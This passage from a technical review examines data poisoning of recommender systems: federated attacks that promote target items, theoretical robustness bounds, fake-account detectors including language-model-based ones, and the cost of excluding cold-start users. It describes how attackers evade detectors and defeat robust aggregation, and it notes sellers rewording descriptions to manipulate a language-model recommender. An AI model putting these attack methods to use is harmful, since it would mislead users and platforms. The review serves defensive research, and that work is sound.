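Their results on that dataset fit this calculation better than they fit the general conclusion. They tested attacks that promote items nobody has chosen, with 5% of clients malicious. In the strongest attack, the malicious clients observe which item vectors change most during training, infer that these belong to popular items, and use them as stand-ins for the hidden user vectors. Against a matrix factorisation model without a defence, this attack put the target item in the top ten for 93.4% of users. The median and Krum reduced this to zero, a size limit to 0.1%, and the trimmed mean only to 48.5%.

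With a neural network instead of matrix factorisation, the target reached 100% of users under all the robust rules Zhang and colleagues tested. The formula gives the same false share for both types of model, so it cannot explain the difference. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the part of the network that combines user and item vectors is easier to poison because it is itself learned.

One proposed defence changes how genuine devices train. One term added to the training objective makes the vectors of popular and unpopular items more alike, so an attacker finds it harder to copy what makes an item popular. A second term pushes user vectors away from those of popular items, which makes popular items' vectors poor substitutes for user vectors. Across three attacks, the defence kept the target's exposure to at most 1.25% with matrix factorisation and eliminated it with the neural network. However,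 it works by hiding information from the attacker and does not change which updates are in the majority. There is little reason to expect it to stop the random-noise attack on Steam, which used no such information.

### What the theory says about ratings stored centrally

Most recommenders still store their ratings in one place, where a fake account can submit only ratings within the normal range. Wang and Xu (2012), in *Stability of Matrix Factorization for Collaborative Filtering*, asked how far false ratings can distort matrix factorisation under these conditions. Let $E$ be the table of corruptions, $|\Omega|$ the number of recorded ratings, $m$ the number of items, $n$ the number of users and $r$ the length of each vector. Ratings run from $-k$ to $k$, and $n$ is at least as large as $m$. With high probability, the root-mean-square error over the whole table satisfies

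$$\text{error}\le\frac{\|P_\Omega(E)\|}{\sqrt{|\Omega|}}+\frac{\|E\|}{\sqrt{mn}}+Ck\left(\frac{nr\log n}{|\Omega|}\right)^{1/4}$$

where $P_\Omega$ keeps only the recorded cells and $C$ is an unspecified constant. The first two terms are the typical size of the corruption, measured over the recorded ratings and over the whole table. The last is the price of the empty cells.

This last term shrinks so slowly that halving it would take 16 times as many ratings. For MovieLens 32M with ten numbers per vector, $nr\log n$ is about 24 million and there are about 32 million ratings, so the term is about $0.93\,Ck$.

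Wang and Xu analyse targeted attacks, in which fake accounts behave like honest users except on a few target items. Such an attack adds at most $4k\sqrt{s\,n_e/|\Omega|}$ to the error, where $n_e$ is the number of fake accounts and $s$ is the largest number of targets per account. On MovieLens 32M, 2,000 fake accounts with one target each would add at most 0.06 stars. Wang and Xu conclude that factorisation is robust to such attacks.

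Like Yan and Van Roy's bound, this result covers only average error, and one item hardly affects the average over a whole table. If an attacker made every user's predicted rating for one of the 80,000 films wrong by four stars, the error over the whole table would be only 0.014 stars. The attacker could therefore control that film's predictions completely without exceeding the bound. Fang and colleagues' attack on factorisation shows that 1% fake users can be enough to promote individual items widely.

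In a mass attack, the fake accounts give many ratings that do not fit the pattern of honest tastes. Predictions for honest users stay accurate if the number of such accounts is below

$$\frac{\sqrt n}{\kappa^2 r}\cdot\frac{\mathbb E|Y_{ij}|^2}{k^2}$$

where $Y_{ij}$ is a true rating and $\kappa$ measures how much stronger the main pattern in people's tastes is than the weakest of the $r$ patterns. Even in the best case, when $\kappa=1$ and the last fraction equals 1, a site with 200,000 users and ten numbers per vector could be sure of withstanding only 44 such accounts.

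The result also requires a much fuller table than real sites have. The share of filled cells must exceed $1/m^{1/4}$, so with a catalogue of 80,000 films, the average user must have rated more than about 4,800. The average in MovieLens 32M is about 160. Each user's number of ratings must also be within 50% of the target rate, which rules out cold-start users.

Wang and Xu ran simulations on a table of 1,000 users and 1,000 items. The error stayed small as they added targeted attackers but grew substantially as they added mass attackers. With few mass attackers, most of the error was in the fake accounts' own rows, but as their number grew, honest users were affected almost as badly. The theory assumes that recorded ratings are a uniformly random sample of the table, although real ratings cluster on popular items. It also assumes that training finds the best possible solution, which alternating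 least squares does not guarantee.

### A limit for every algorithm

Chen, Xu and colleagues (2011) proved in *Matrix completion with column manipulation* that, in the worst case, no algorithm can do without an honest majority for each item. They studied a table in which honest users' ratings follow $r$ underlying patterns exactly, each honest rating is recorded with probability $p$, and fake users can give any rating to any item.

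In the simplest case, there is one pattern and every user is equally informative. An item has about $pn$ genuine ratings, so if more fake accounts than this rate it, they outnumber its genuine raters. If the fakes also agree perfectly with the honest pattern on every other item, the item has two sets of ratings, each from accounts that look honest everywhere else, and nothing in the table shows which set is genuine.

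The general theorem applies to a table with as many items as users. Let $\gamma$ be the number of fake users divided by the number of honest ones. Any algorithm will fail to recover the true patterns with probability at least 1/16, for some choice of table and fake ratings, if

$$\gamma\ge\frac{2p}{\mu r}$$

Here $\mu$ measures how unevenly the information is spread, and is 1 when every user and item carries an equal share. The attacker needs fewer accounts when the table is sparser or tastes are more varied. Variety helps the attacker because, as Shams and Leith found, ratings from other taste groups may do little to protect an item within one group. If honest users form ten separate groups, each group supplies only about a tenth of an item's ratings, and the fakes need to outnumber only that tenth.

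A rough calculation for MovieLens-100K, with $\mu=1$ and ten patterns, gives a limit of about 1.3% fake users, or 12 accounts. The theorem concerns exact recovery under the worst possible attack, so a system beyond the limit may still make useful predictions. But it also assumes that all items are equally likely to be rated. In a long-tailed catalogue, an item with five ratings would reach its own limit with far fewer fake users than the average suggests.

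Chen and colleagues also designed an algorithm that tolerates some fakes. It first deletes random ratings from accounts that have unusually many, so that no account dominates. It then splits the table into a part $L$, which should contain few patterns, and a part $C$, which should be non-zero for only a few users, by minimising

$$\|L\|_*+\lambda\|C\|_{1,2}$$

subject to $L+C$ matching the remaining ratings. The first term is a measure of how many patterns $L$ contains and how strong they are. The second adds up the size of each user's column in $C$, so the program marks as few users as possible as manipulators.

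The algorithm provably works if the table is full enough and

$$\gamma\le c\,\frac{p}{(\mu r)^{3/2}\log^3(m+n)}$$

for some constant $c$. Chen and colleagues call this near-optimal, because for a fixed $\mu r$ it differs from the impossibility result only by logarithmic factors. Those factors are large in practice. For MovieLens-100K with ten patterns, the formula without its constant allows about 0.004 of an account, so it offers no usable guarantee there.

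Simpler attacks are much easier to withstand. In simulations where the fake users' ratings were random and independent, the algorithm recovered the honest users' part of the table even when fake users substantially outnumbered honest ones. The strict limit applies to fake users who coordinate their ratings and imitate honest tastes.

### Newer rules for combining sparse updates

*Rethinking Byzantine Robustness* leaves the design of a robust rule for rarely chosen items to future work. Some researchers have since proposed rules for sequential recommenders, which use the order of a user's choices. *DARTS* (2025) proposes a hybrid rule inspired by the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates. *Robust Aggregation for Federated Sequential Recommendation with Sparse and Poisoned Data* (Nguyen, 2026) addresses sparse histories and false updates together.

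The geometric median treats an item's vector as a whole, whereas the ordinary median handles each number separately. With the geometric median, it is therefore harder for attackers to exploit combinations of numbers that look normal individually. But both medians have a breakdown point of one half, so if the server applies the geometric median to each item separately, 100 coordinated clients can still defeat it for an item with 50 genuine updates.

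To do better than robust averaging, a server needs evidence from outside the item in question. *Untargeted Attack against Federated Recommendation Systems via Poisonous Item Embeddings* (2022) describes one way to obtain it. The attack makes item vectors collapse into a few dense clusters, which worsens everyone's recommendations. As a defence, all clients take on an additional training task, and the server estimates how evenly spread the item vectors would be after each client's updates. Updates that would bunch the vectors together stand out even if they are in the majority for some items. The paper suggests combining this check with robust averaging. The check would have much less to detect if a client changed only one target item and behaved honestly on all the others.

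## Why a new user and a fake one look alike

When fake accounts outnumber an item's genuine raters, an operator can try to find and delete the fakes before training. Wang and colleagues sort detection methods into three types: classifiers trained on labelled examples of genuine and fake users, clustering methods that look for unusual groups without labels, and methods that estimate how much to trust each piece of data. All three need enough data to describe how an account behaves, which a new user has not yet supplied.

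### What detectors measure

Many detectors start from how far a user's ratings lie from each item's average. Huang, Mu and colleagues (2021), in *Data Poisoning Attacks to Deep Learning Based Recommender Systems*, built a detector on five features of this general kind. One of them, rating deviation from mean agreement, is

$$\text{RDMA}_u=\frac{1}{|I_u|}\sum_{i\in I_u}\frac{|r_{ui}-\bar r_i|}{c_i}$$

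where $I_u$ is the set of items that user $u$ has rated, $\bar r_i$ is the average rating of item $i$ and $c_i$ is its number of ratings. Dividing by $c_i$ gives more weight to disagreements about rarely rated items, which is where fake ratings do most damage.

This weighting makes newcomers with unusual tastes look suspicious. Suppose a user's ratings differ from the average by 2 stars for a film with five ratings, and by 0.8 stars for every other film they have rated, each of which has 200 ratings. The user's suspicion score is 0.136 if they have rated three films in total but 0.008 if they have rated 100, so the same disagreement about the same film gives the newcomer a score about 17 times as high.

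The measure can also make genuine users look more suspicious than fake ones. Suppose five genuine users give a film 3 stars and 50 fake accounts give it 5. The average rises to 4.82, so each fake rating deviates from it by 0.18 stars and each genuine one by 1.82.

Another of the five features compares the items a user rated highest with the other items that user rated. A newcomer who has rated only three films, all with five stars, has no other items to compare, so the formula is undefined.

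Other detectors look for accounts that resemble each other, since one attacker often generates many profiles by the same rule. *Shilling Attack Detection*, for example, groups profiles by their filler ratings. *Attack Detection Using Item Vector Shift in Matrix Factorisation Recommenders* (Shams and Leith, 2023) tests an older method that uses principal component analysis to reduce each user's ratings to a few coordinates and flags the tenth of users closest to the origin. On MovieLens-100K, the method caught every fake account in one standard attack when the fillers came from the most popular 60% of films, but none when they came from the most popular 20%, because the fake profiles then overlapped with other users' profiles about as much as genuine ones do.

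Timing is a third source of evidence. A sudden run of high ratings may mean that an attacker has just added a batch of accounts, but honest viewers also tend to rate a film soon after its release. Shams and Leith note that one timing-based method has results only for items with at least 500 ratings.

Detectors can also search for groups of accounts that repeatedly review the same products. *Detecting Fake Reviewer Groups in Dynamic Networks (2026)* notes that new products have so few reviews that a fake group can quickly dominate them and mislead detection algorithms later on. Short account histories also make this search harder, because an account with only one review has no repeated behavior to detect.

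### How noisy a short profile is

A small calculation shows how much a deviation score depends on chance. If genuine ratings differ from the item's average by 0.8 stars on average, with a standard deviation of 0.6, a user's mean deviation over $n$ ratings has a standard error of $0.6/\sqrt n$. If a crude attack produces ratings that differ by 1.1 stars on average, an operator who flags every account with a mean deviation above 1.1 catches about half of the fakes. The last column gives the share of genuine users flagged, assuming normally distributed means, which is only a rough approximation for the shortest profiles.

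| Ratings in profile | Standard error (stars) | Genuine users flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 31% |
| 3 | 0.35 | 19% |
| 10 | 0.19 | 6% |
| 20 | 0.13 | 1.3% |
| 100 | 0.06 | almost none |

The same rule is therefore harmless to users with 100 ratings but removes a fifth of those with three. In practice it would also remove some genuine users with long profiles, because some people consistently disagree with the majority, and more ratings make that clearer.

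More ratings also don't help much if an attacker's filler ratings look genuine, because then only the target rating stands out. If the target rating is 2 stars from the average, it adds 0.4 stars to the mean deviation of a three-rating profile, where the standard error is 0.35. In an eleven-rating profile, it adds 0.11 stars, and the standard error is 0.18. An honest user who disagrees just as strongly about one film gets the same score.

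### Why most of the removed accounts can be genuine

Even a fairly accurate detector removes more genuine users than fake ones if fakes are rare. Huang and colleagues tested theirs on MovieLens-100K. They trained it separately for each kind of attack, on 300 genuine and 300 fake users, so its training data included examples of the attack it was meant to find. A classifier first uses the five features to pick out suspicious users. The detector then counts the top ratings each film received from those users, treats any film with more than about four as a likely target, and removes the suspicious users who gave such a film their top rating.

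The detector wrongly removed at most 0.5% of genuine users and missed at most 5.6% of fakes in tests against three simpler attacks. These error rates rose to about 12% and 30%, respectively, against the attack that Huang and colleagues designed.

Apply those last two rates to a site with 10,000 genuine users and 100 fake ones:

| | Removed | Kept |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine users | 1,200 | 8,800 |
| Fake users | 70 | 30 |

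About 94% of the 1,270 removed accounts are genuine. The detector reduces the fake share of the remaining accounts from 1% to 0.3%, but it removes 17 genuine users for every fake one. On a test set with equal numbers of genuine and fake accounts, the same error rates would look acceptable, since 85% of the removed accounts would be fake. For even half of the removed accounts to be fake on the larger site, the detector could wrongly flag at most 0.7% of genuine users.

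These figures probably overstate how well the detector handles newcomers. Everyone in MovieLens-100K has at least 20 ratings, so the 12% is the rate for people who have already given the system a reasonable amount of evidence. Huang and colleagues don't break down the errors by length of history.

The second phase should have cleared many of the genuine users who were wrongly flagged, and it did so against the simpler attacks. Against the new attack, it only lowered the share of genuine users wrongly flagged from 14.1% to just under 13%. This is probably because 14.1% of 943 users is about 133 people, enough to give many popular films more than four top ratings even without the fake users.

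In the smallest attack, which added about five fake accounts, the published rates imply that the detector removed about 120 genuine users and three fakes. The target item's top-ten hit ratio rose only from 0.25% to 0.30%, compared with 0.67% in the largest attack. Huang and colleagues attribute the low figure partly to the removal of many genuine users who had rated the target item, so it isn't clear evidence that the detector worked. Removing even a few genuine raters can matter a lot for an item that has only five.

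### New items are just as hard to judge

An operator can also monitor items instead of users. Shams and Leith take an item's new ratings in blocks and recalculate its vector after each block. If the vector's distance to a chosen taste group has changed too much from the original, they leave that block out of training. The accounts stay and continue to receive recommendations.

The method relies on honest ratings leaving an item's vector roughly where it was, but they can move a new item's vector much further. In the one-number model of matrix factorisation with $\lambda=1$, a rating one star above the current prediction moves an item with four earlier ratings by about 0.17 stars, and an item with 100 by about 0.01. In Shams and Leith's simulation, vectors settled after about 100 genuine ratings. Before that point, a jump may only mean that the system is still learning what the item is like.

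They therefore tested the method only on items with at least 20 to 25 genuine ratings from each taste group. With four groups, as in their other experiments, that means 80 to 100 ratings per item. The average film in MovieLens-100K has 59 ratings. The average title on Amazon Instant Video has 4.5, so at most 6% of titles there can have 80 or more.

For items that qualify, the method caught between 84% and 100% of fake blocks in standard attacks with 5% fake users. Attackers who disguised their ratings were harder to catch. With a false-alarm rate below 10%, the method detected about 80% of one type of disguised attack and 60% of another. Near-perfect detection raised the false-alarm rate to about 35%. The base-rate problem applies here too. If one block in 100 is fake, a 10% false-alarm rate means discarding about ten honest blocks for each fake one.

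The method failed when fake users made up less than 1% of the total. Shams and Leith argue that such attacks are too weak to matter because they barely move the vector. Their argument is reasonable for an item with 100 genuine ratings, but not for one with five, since even a 1% attack on MovieLens-100K adds nine fake accounts.

Shams and Leith, like Lam and Riedl, suggest getting a new item's first ratings from trusted sources such as critics. They would also ask randomly chosen users, and keep unprompted ratings out of training until there are enough. The site can still recommend the item in the meantime. This approach may work better for a film studio's new release than for the thousands of obscure titles that no critic will review.

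### Reviewers with only one review

Wang, Liu and Zhao (2017), in *Handling Cold-Start Problem in Review Spam Detection*, asked whether a system can tell if a new reviewer's first review is fake as soon as it appears. They trained classifiers on Yelp reviews from before 2012 and tested them on the first reviews of people who joined later. Half of the test reviews were fake, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

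| Evidence used | Accuracy, hotels | Accuracy, restaurants |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of adjacent words | 55.9% | 55.8% |
| Word pairs and three behavioural features | 61.1% | 58.5% |
| The same, after the reviewer has posted more | 67.5% | 59.1% |
| Their own model, first review only | 65.3% | 62.0% |

The three behavioural features were the review's length, how far its rating differed from the business's other ratings, and how similar it was to the business's other reviews. Most other features were useless at this stage. The time between a reviewer's first and last reviews, a common measure, usually takes months to become informative. Waiting helped more for hotels, whose new reviewers went on to post about 54 more reviews on average, than for restaurants, whose reviewers posted about 10.

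Their own model uses existing reviewers' histories in place of the one a new reviewer lacks. It learns a vector for every existing business, reviewer and review, so that the business's vector plus the reviewer's is close to the review's. A neural network computes the review's vector from its words. When a new reviewer posts a review, the network places it near earlier reviews with similar wording, and the classifier in effect treats the new reviewer as if they behaved like the people who wrote those.

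This beat the older features, but its precision and recall imply that it flagged 41% of genuine first reviews for hotels and 55% for restaurants. In the full labelled hotel data, 14% of reviews were fake. At that rate, 1,000 first reviews would include 141 fakes. The model would catch 100 of them, but it would also flag 350 of the 859 genuine reviews.

*DFraud3* (Shehnepoor, Togneri and colleagues, 2020) cites a successor that improved on these results, with 80.0% accuracy on hotels and 75.4% on restaurants, and reports a further gain of 13% on Yelp with a new system. The new system passes information between connected users, reviews and businesses, so a new user who reviews a frequently attacked business becomes more suspect. This evidence is useful, but it counts equally against an honest customer who reviews a restaurant that has bought reviews.

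A genuine first review is also weak evidence that a user is honest. Shehnepoor and colleagues studied 2,121 Yelp fraudsters who mixed genuine reviews with fake ones, and found that 62% had started with genuine ones. A probation period would catch fakers who are in a hurry, but accounts that start with genuine reviews might pass it. An honest person who reviews twice a year would stay on probation for a long time.

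### Detectors that use language models

The newest detectors use language models to analyze what an account has chosen or written. *SemanticShield* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) first picks out users who are unusually similar to another user or who choose an unusually high share of unpopular items. A small language model then classifies each suspect's history as real or fake, using the titles and descriptions of the items in it. Li, Zhou and colleagues trained this model by reinforcement learning, with a larger penalty for missing a fake user than for flagging a genuine one.

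The tests of SemanticShield used MovieLens-1M, the MIND news articles and Amazon clothing purchases, and added fake users equal to 1% of the genuine ones. Averaged over six attacks, SemanticShield caught between 99.4% and 100% of fake users and wrongly flagged between 0.07% and 0.51% of genuine ones. The older method based on principal components caught 21% to 34% of fake users and wrongly flagged 17% to 44% of genuine ones. SemanticShield also caught at least 96.7% of fakes in two attacks absent from its training data.

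The next table compares these results with the earlier ones, assuming 100 fakes for every 10,000 genuine users or reviews in each case. It shows how much the results depend on the false-alarm rate.

| Test | Genuine flagged | Fakes caught | Genuine share of all removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues, their own attack | 12% | 70% | 94% |
| Wang, Liu and Zhao, first hotel reviews | 41% | 71% | 98% |
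| SemanticShield, clothing | 0.51% | 99.7% | 34% |
| SemanticShield, MovieLens-1M | 0.07% | 100% | 7% |

These high detection rates may not hold for new users, because the genuine users in these tests were mostly not newcomers. MovieLens-1M leaves out anyone with fewer than 20 ratings. The clothing data originally covered about 2.5 million users, but Li, Zhou and colleagues kept only the 10,560 most active, or 0.4%. Each fake user had as many interactions as the average genuine one, so the language model always received a substantial fake history as input.

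With three items, both stages have much less evidence. The share of unpopular items can only be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%, so a single obscure choice may be enough to flag a user. It is also hard to tell from three titles whether a history makes sense. An account whose first purchases are a child's raincoat, a hat for a wedding and a pair of work boots might be a fake with random fillers, or it might belong to a parent who needed all three that month. An attacker who expected this kind of audit could also choose fillers that belong together, with no extra effort.

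Kostin, Díaz García and Gutiérrez-Batista (2026), in *A Hybrid RAG Framework for Deceptive Review Detection*, judge the text of reviews. Their system combines a trained classifier with a search through 768,683 Yelp reviews, labelled by Yelp's own filter, and passes the classifier's score and the most similar reviews to a language model for a decision. On 3,000 product reviews from outside its original training domain, half of them machine-written, it reached an F1 score of 0.90 after brief extra training. (F1 combines the share of flagged reviews that are fake and the share of fakes flagged, with 1 as the maximum.)

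That test is easier than the one a site faces today. The fake reviews came from ULMFiT and GPT-2, language models from 2018 and 2019, and Kostin and colleagues say that current models can mass-produce text indistinguishable from human writing. They also discarded every review shorter than 30 characters as too short to classify, so the test would exclude a newcomer whose only review is "Great steaks".

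If the recommender is itself a language model, a seller can also raise a product's ranking by rewording its description, without creating any accounts. In *GuardAgent*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) built a detector for this, which revises its own written rules after each batch of mistakes. The existing detectors they compared it with tended to either pass almost everything or raise too many false alarms.

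### Evidence from devices, networks and purchases

A new account has no history, but the phone behind it may have one. If the same phone has already posted reviews from 40 accounts, the 41st is suspicious from its first day. *JARVIS* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at the Chinese retailer JD.com that uses such links. The system finds the 25 most similar reviews from the past 30 days, adds the users, devices, internet addresses and products connected to them, and gives the whole network to a language model to judge.

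On a dataset of 300,000 reviews, JARVIS found 90.1% of the fakes, and 98.8% of the reviews it flagged were fake. For the retailer's previous system, those figures were 83.0% and 95.3%. Removing the information about users, devices, addresses and products hurt the results more than removing the related reviews. This suggests that evidence from outside the review helps a lot in detecting fakes, though Lu and colleagues don't report separate results for first-time reviewers.

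The JARVIS paper also doesn't report the share of fakes in the test data, so it's hard to apply the 98.8% figure to other settings. If half of the test reviews were fake, JARVIS wrongly flagged about 1.1% of the genuine ones. At that rate, on a site where 1% of reviews are fake, more than half of the reviews it flagged would be genuine. If a tenth of the test reviews were fake, about 12% of the reviews it flagged on that site would be genuine. JD.com partly avoids the problem by running the system only when review statistics look abnormal or a person requests a check, which should raise the share of fakes among the reviews it examines.

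Device and network evidence is harder to forge than a rating, since an attacker needs many phones and connections instead of many usernames. But it can also make honest people look like a coordinated group, such as students in a dormitory, a family with one tablet, or customers of a mobile network that puts many phones behind one address. Regular customers have other activity that might show they are genuine, while a newcomer has only the shared device or network.

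Requiring proof of purchase makes fake ratings even more expensive, because each one then requires a sale. It did not stop the Amazon sellers studied by He and colleagues, because the reviewers they paid were real customers. Each reviewer had their own device and a genuine order for the item, so none of this evidence would have marked their accounts as fake. A rule that counts only verified purchases would also exclude an honest newcomer who saw a film at a cinema or received a product as a gift.

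## What is lost when cold-start users are left out of training

An operator who cannot tell new users from fake ones could train only on accounts with at least $k$ ratings. The other accounts would still receive recommendations, but the model would learn nothing from their ratings.

Researchers already routinely leave out users with few ratings, though not to stop fakes. Mancino, Di Fazio and colleagues (2026), in *Data Processing for Offline Evaluation in Recommender Systems*, reviewed how 517 papers prepared their data. Of the steps they recorded, 28% set a minimum activity level for users and another 25% set one for items. One reason is that a test needs some of each user's ratings for training and others for checking the predictions. Joseph Konstan, a founder of MovieLens, gave this reason when Beel and Brunel asked him why most MovieLens datasets leave out people with fewer than 20 ratings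 (*Data Pruning in Recommender Systems Research*, 2019). He added that a person's first ratings mostly reflect which films the site shows to newcomers.

### How much a threshold removes

Winter (2025), in *Dataset Pruning in RecSys and ML*, measured what is lost as the threshold rises. Winter used random samples of 3 million interactions each from Yelp, an unfiltered version of MovieLens, and Gowalla's records of visits to places, and kept only ratings of four stars or more for Yelp and MovieLens. The percentages below are calculated from the published counts.

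| Dataset | Minimum per user | Users removed | Ratings or visits removed | Items removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 5 | 86% | 42% | 12% |
| Yelp | 10 | 95% | 60% | 21% |
| Yelp | 20 | 98% | 73% | 32% |
| MovieLens | 5 | 50% | 9% | 1% |
| MovieLens | 10 | 70% | 21% | 2% |
| MovieLens | 20 | 85% | 39% | 5% |
| Gowalla | 5 | 25% | 2% | 1% |
| Gowalla | 10 | 41% | 6% | 4% |
| Gowalla | 20 | 65% | 17% | 12% |

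By comparison, the detector built by Huang and colleagues wrongly removed about 12% of genuine users in its hardest test.

The sampling exaggerates these losses, especially for MovieLens. Drawing interactions at random cut the average MovieLens user's history from 102 ratings to 11. In Beel and Brunel's sample, which averaged 98 ratings per user, a minimum of 20 ratings removed 42% of users but only 5% of ratings. The Yelp figures are closer to reality, because the average history shrank only from 4.0 ratings to 3.2. Data from a real shop, the retailer Daraz in Bangladesh, shows similar losses. *Leveraging Code-Mixed Product Metadata and User Feedback for Personalized Recommendation* (2026) required at least ten interactions per user and three per product, which left 4.2% of users and 32.8% of interactions.

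When users and items must both have a minimum number of ratings, removing one can push another below the minimum. Suppose both minimums are two. Ann and Ben have each rated films X and Y, Cara has rated Y and Z, and Dan has rated only Z. Removing Dan leaves Z with one rating, so Z is removed too. Cara then has only one rating left and is also removed, although she met the minimum at the start. Repeating these removals until every remaining user and item meets the minimum is called k-core filtering.

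Many papers apply each filtering step only once or do not report whether they repeated it. *Where Do We Go From Here?* (2022) found that, with a minimum of five interactions, the choice of whether to filter users or items first changed the number of users left in one Amazon dataset by about 22,000. Higher minimums can leave datasets too small to test. When *Optimal Dataset Size for Recommender Systems* (2025) required at least 30 interactions per user and item, only four of its datasets were still large enough.

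### Excluded users have no vector

Matrix factorisation learns no vector for a user left out of training, so all such users may get the same list of well-liked items. Fang and colleagues point out that genuine users lose their personalised recommendations in this way when a detector wrongly excludes them. Some systems do worse, such as the graph-based model in *Retraining A Graph-based Recommender with Interests Disentanglement* (2023), which gives unseen users random vectors and bases its recommendations on them.

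This can also happen to established customers if the threshold counts only recent activity. In *ChoirRec* (2025), users with little recent activity made up roughly 55% of the user base. The retraining paper divided its data into periods and found that, on average, between 64% and 81% of the users active in one period had also been active in the previous one. The rest were new or returning after a gap. The system can keep a returning customer's vector by storing it from the last active period or by including inactive users every time it retrains.

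An operator can avoid this loss without putting excluded users back into training. Once the item vectors are fixed, the user formula for matrix factorisation gives a vector for anyone with at least one rating. Other models don't store user vectors. *On Sampling Collaborative Filtering Datasets* (Sachdeva, Wu and McAuley, 2022) describes two of these. Mult-VAE turns the set of items a person has chosen into a short list of numbers, and then into a score for every item. SASRec does something similar with the order of the choices. Both can recommend items to someone who was not in the training data once that person has chosen at least one item.

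However, these models still learn how items relate to each other from the users kept in training. If only heavy users are kept, the model uses their habits to turn a newcomer's three choices into recommendations. Training on less data can also make recommendations worse for the users who are kept. When Winter trained and tested Mult-VAE only on users who met the threshold, its average accuracy across five datasets fell by 22% with a minimum of 5 and by 27% with a minimum of 10.

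### Items lose honest raters

Every excluded user takes some honest ratings away from items. In Winter's Yelp sample, the average business has 18.3 ratings. With minimums of 5, 10 and 20, this falls to 10.6, 7.4 and 4.9, counting businesses left with none. Suppose ten fake accounts meet the minimum and rate a business two stars above its current prediction. The one-number formula with $\lambda=1$ gives these results for a business with the average number of ratings:

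| Minimum per user | Honest ratings left | Rise in predicted rating |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.3 | 0.68 stars |
| 5 | 10.6 | 0.93 stars |
| 10 | 7.4 | 1.09 stars |
| 20 | 4.9 | 1.26 stars |

Without a threshold, honest ratings outnumber the ten fakes and a median would hold. With a minimum of 10 or 20, they do not.

Items with few ratings are the most likely to lose all of them. On Yelp, requiring at least 10 ratings per user would remove about 60% of ratings. If each rating independently had a 60% chance of removal, a business with three ratings would have a 22% chance of losing all three, while a business with 20 would almost certainly keep at least one.

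The loss also depends on what light users rate. *Precision Tracked Transformer via Kalman Filtering, Kriging and Process Noise* found that light users on MovieLens-1M tend to choose more popular films, so leaving them out would mostly remove ratings from films that have many others. This may help explain why a minimum of 20 ratings removed 39% of ratings but only 5% of films from Winter's MovieLens sample. Light users of Amazon's sports products show no such tendency, so the loss there would be spread more evenly across popular and obscure items.

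The threshold also removes some fake ratings, which could make up for the loss of honest ones. If we ignore the penalty, an item becomes harder to manipulate only if the threshold removes a larger share of its fake ratings than of its honest ones. With a minimum of 10 ratings per user, the threshold would have to remove more than 60% of a typical Yelp business's fake ratings.

### Fake accounts can meet the threshold

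An attacker can choose how many items a fake account rates, while a genuine newcomer has only had time to rate a few. Fang and colleagues' standard fake profile has 11 ratings, enough to meet a minimum of 10. Suppose an attacker adds about 9,500 fake accounts, equal to 1% of the genuine users in Winter's Yelp sample, and all the fakes meet the minimum. They would make up 7% of the accounts used for training with a minimum of 5 ratings, 16% with 10 and 35% with 20, because raising the minimum removes only genuine users.

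Raising the minimum further may not help, because fake accounts can be as active as genuine ones. In *Poisoning Federated Recommender Systems with Fake Users* (2024), each Yelp user's device sent updates for an average of 76 items, with a range of 28 to 2,046. These counts include items that the device had sampled but the user had not chosen. One fake account covered 83 items over the whole attack.

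A burst of ratings is not necessarily suspicious. In *Our Model Achieves Excellent Performance on MovieLens*, Fan, Ji and colleagues (2023) studied 24,812 people who had each rated at least 35 films between 2015 and 2018. Nearly half had entered all their ratings in a single day, partly because MovieLens asks new members to rate 15 films before they can use the full system.

Longer profiles may make each fake account more influential. In a test with matrix factorisation, *A Unified Causal Framework for Auditing Recommender Systems for Ethical Concerns* (2024) found that the most active users could change a randomly chosen person's recommendations more than moderately active users could. The test used genuine accounts, so it only suggests that an attacker might gain influence by giving fake accounts longer profiles.

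A threshold still excludes accounts that rate only one product. It also makes an attack more expensive if each rating requires a purchase, and it gives a detector more ratings to examine. These benefits are greatest against careless attackers and on sites where activity costs money.

### What newcomers lose when a model learns from heavy users

Many recommenders serve active users better even when everyone is in the training data. The baseline model in *MARS* (2025) had an AUC of 0.80 for the most active fifth of MovieLens-1M users and 0.71 for the least active fifth. (AUC is the chance that a model ranks an item the user liked above one the user did not, so guessing scores 0.5.) In *User-oriented Fairness in Recommendation* (2021), Li, Chen and Fu found that a small group of active users received much better recommendations than the inactive majority. All the methods tested in *Balanced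 Co-Clustering of Users and Items for Embedding Table Compression* (2026) did better for active users.

The gap is not universal, since both models compared in *MCLMR* (2026) did better for less active users on three Chinese shopping datasets. *Experiments on Generalizability of User-Oriented Fairness in Recommender Systems* (2022) found that the success of attempts to narrow the gap depends strongly on where researchers draw the line between groups. A gap also does not show that leaving light users out of training would widen it, because people with short histories are harder to predict for in any case.

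A better reason to expect harm is that newcomers can behave differently from regular users. *POSO* (Dai, Lin and colleagues, 2021) studied new users of a short-video app run by the Chinese company Kuaishou. They watched fewer videos than regular users and spent less time on each, but they finished a larger share of them and gave more likes. A model trained only on regular users might overestimate the interest behind a newcomer's like.

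Including new users in training did not solve the problem. They supplied less than 5% of the training examples. The model also received a signal marking them as new, but blanking it out hardly changed the model's internal activity. Dai and colleagues then added components that could respond differently to different groups of users, which raised new users' watch time by 7.75%. Such components need to learn from new users' examples, many of which an activity threshold would remove.

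Changes to training that help active users can hurt inactive ones. Xuan (2023), in *On User-side Fairness in Negative Sampling for Recommender Systems*, found that sampling more unchosen items as dislikes for each chosen item generally helped active users but could make recommendations worse for inactive ones. Sampling fewer for inactive users gave better results than using the same number for everyone. Conversely, when *How Does Message Passing Improve Collaborative Filtering?* (2024) repeated light users' examples to give them more weight in training, overall performance fell.

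### Experiments that leave inactive users out

Beel and Brunel ran six recommenders on 70,807 MovieLens users, then separately on heavy users, who had at least 20 ratings, and light users, who had fewer. The average root-mean-square error was 0.86 stars for everyone, 0.84 for heavy users and 1.03 for light users. Among people with fewer than ten ratings, it was 1.07. Dropping light users therefore lowered the average error slightly, but Beel and Brunel stress that the recommenders had not improved, because the test had left out the people they served worst. These results do not show how light users would fare under a model trained only on heavy users.

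Winter came closer by training on filtered data and testing on unfiltered data. The next table gives average nDCG scores for ten-item lists. BPR trains matrix factorisation to rank chosen items above unchosen ones, and SimpleX and DiffRec are more recent models.

| Recommender | Minimum 5 | Minimum 10 | Minimum 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleX | 0.2216 | 0.1702 | 0.1123 |
| DiffRec | 0.1155 | 0.0705 | 0.0194 |
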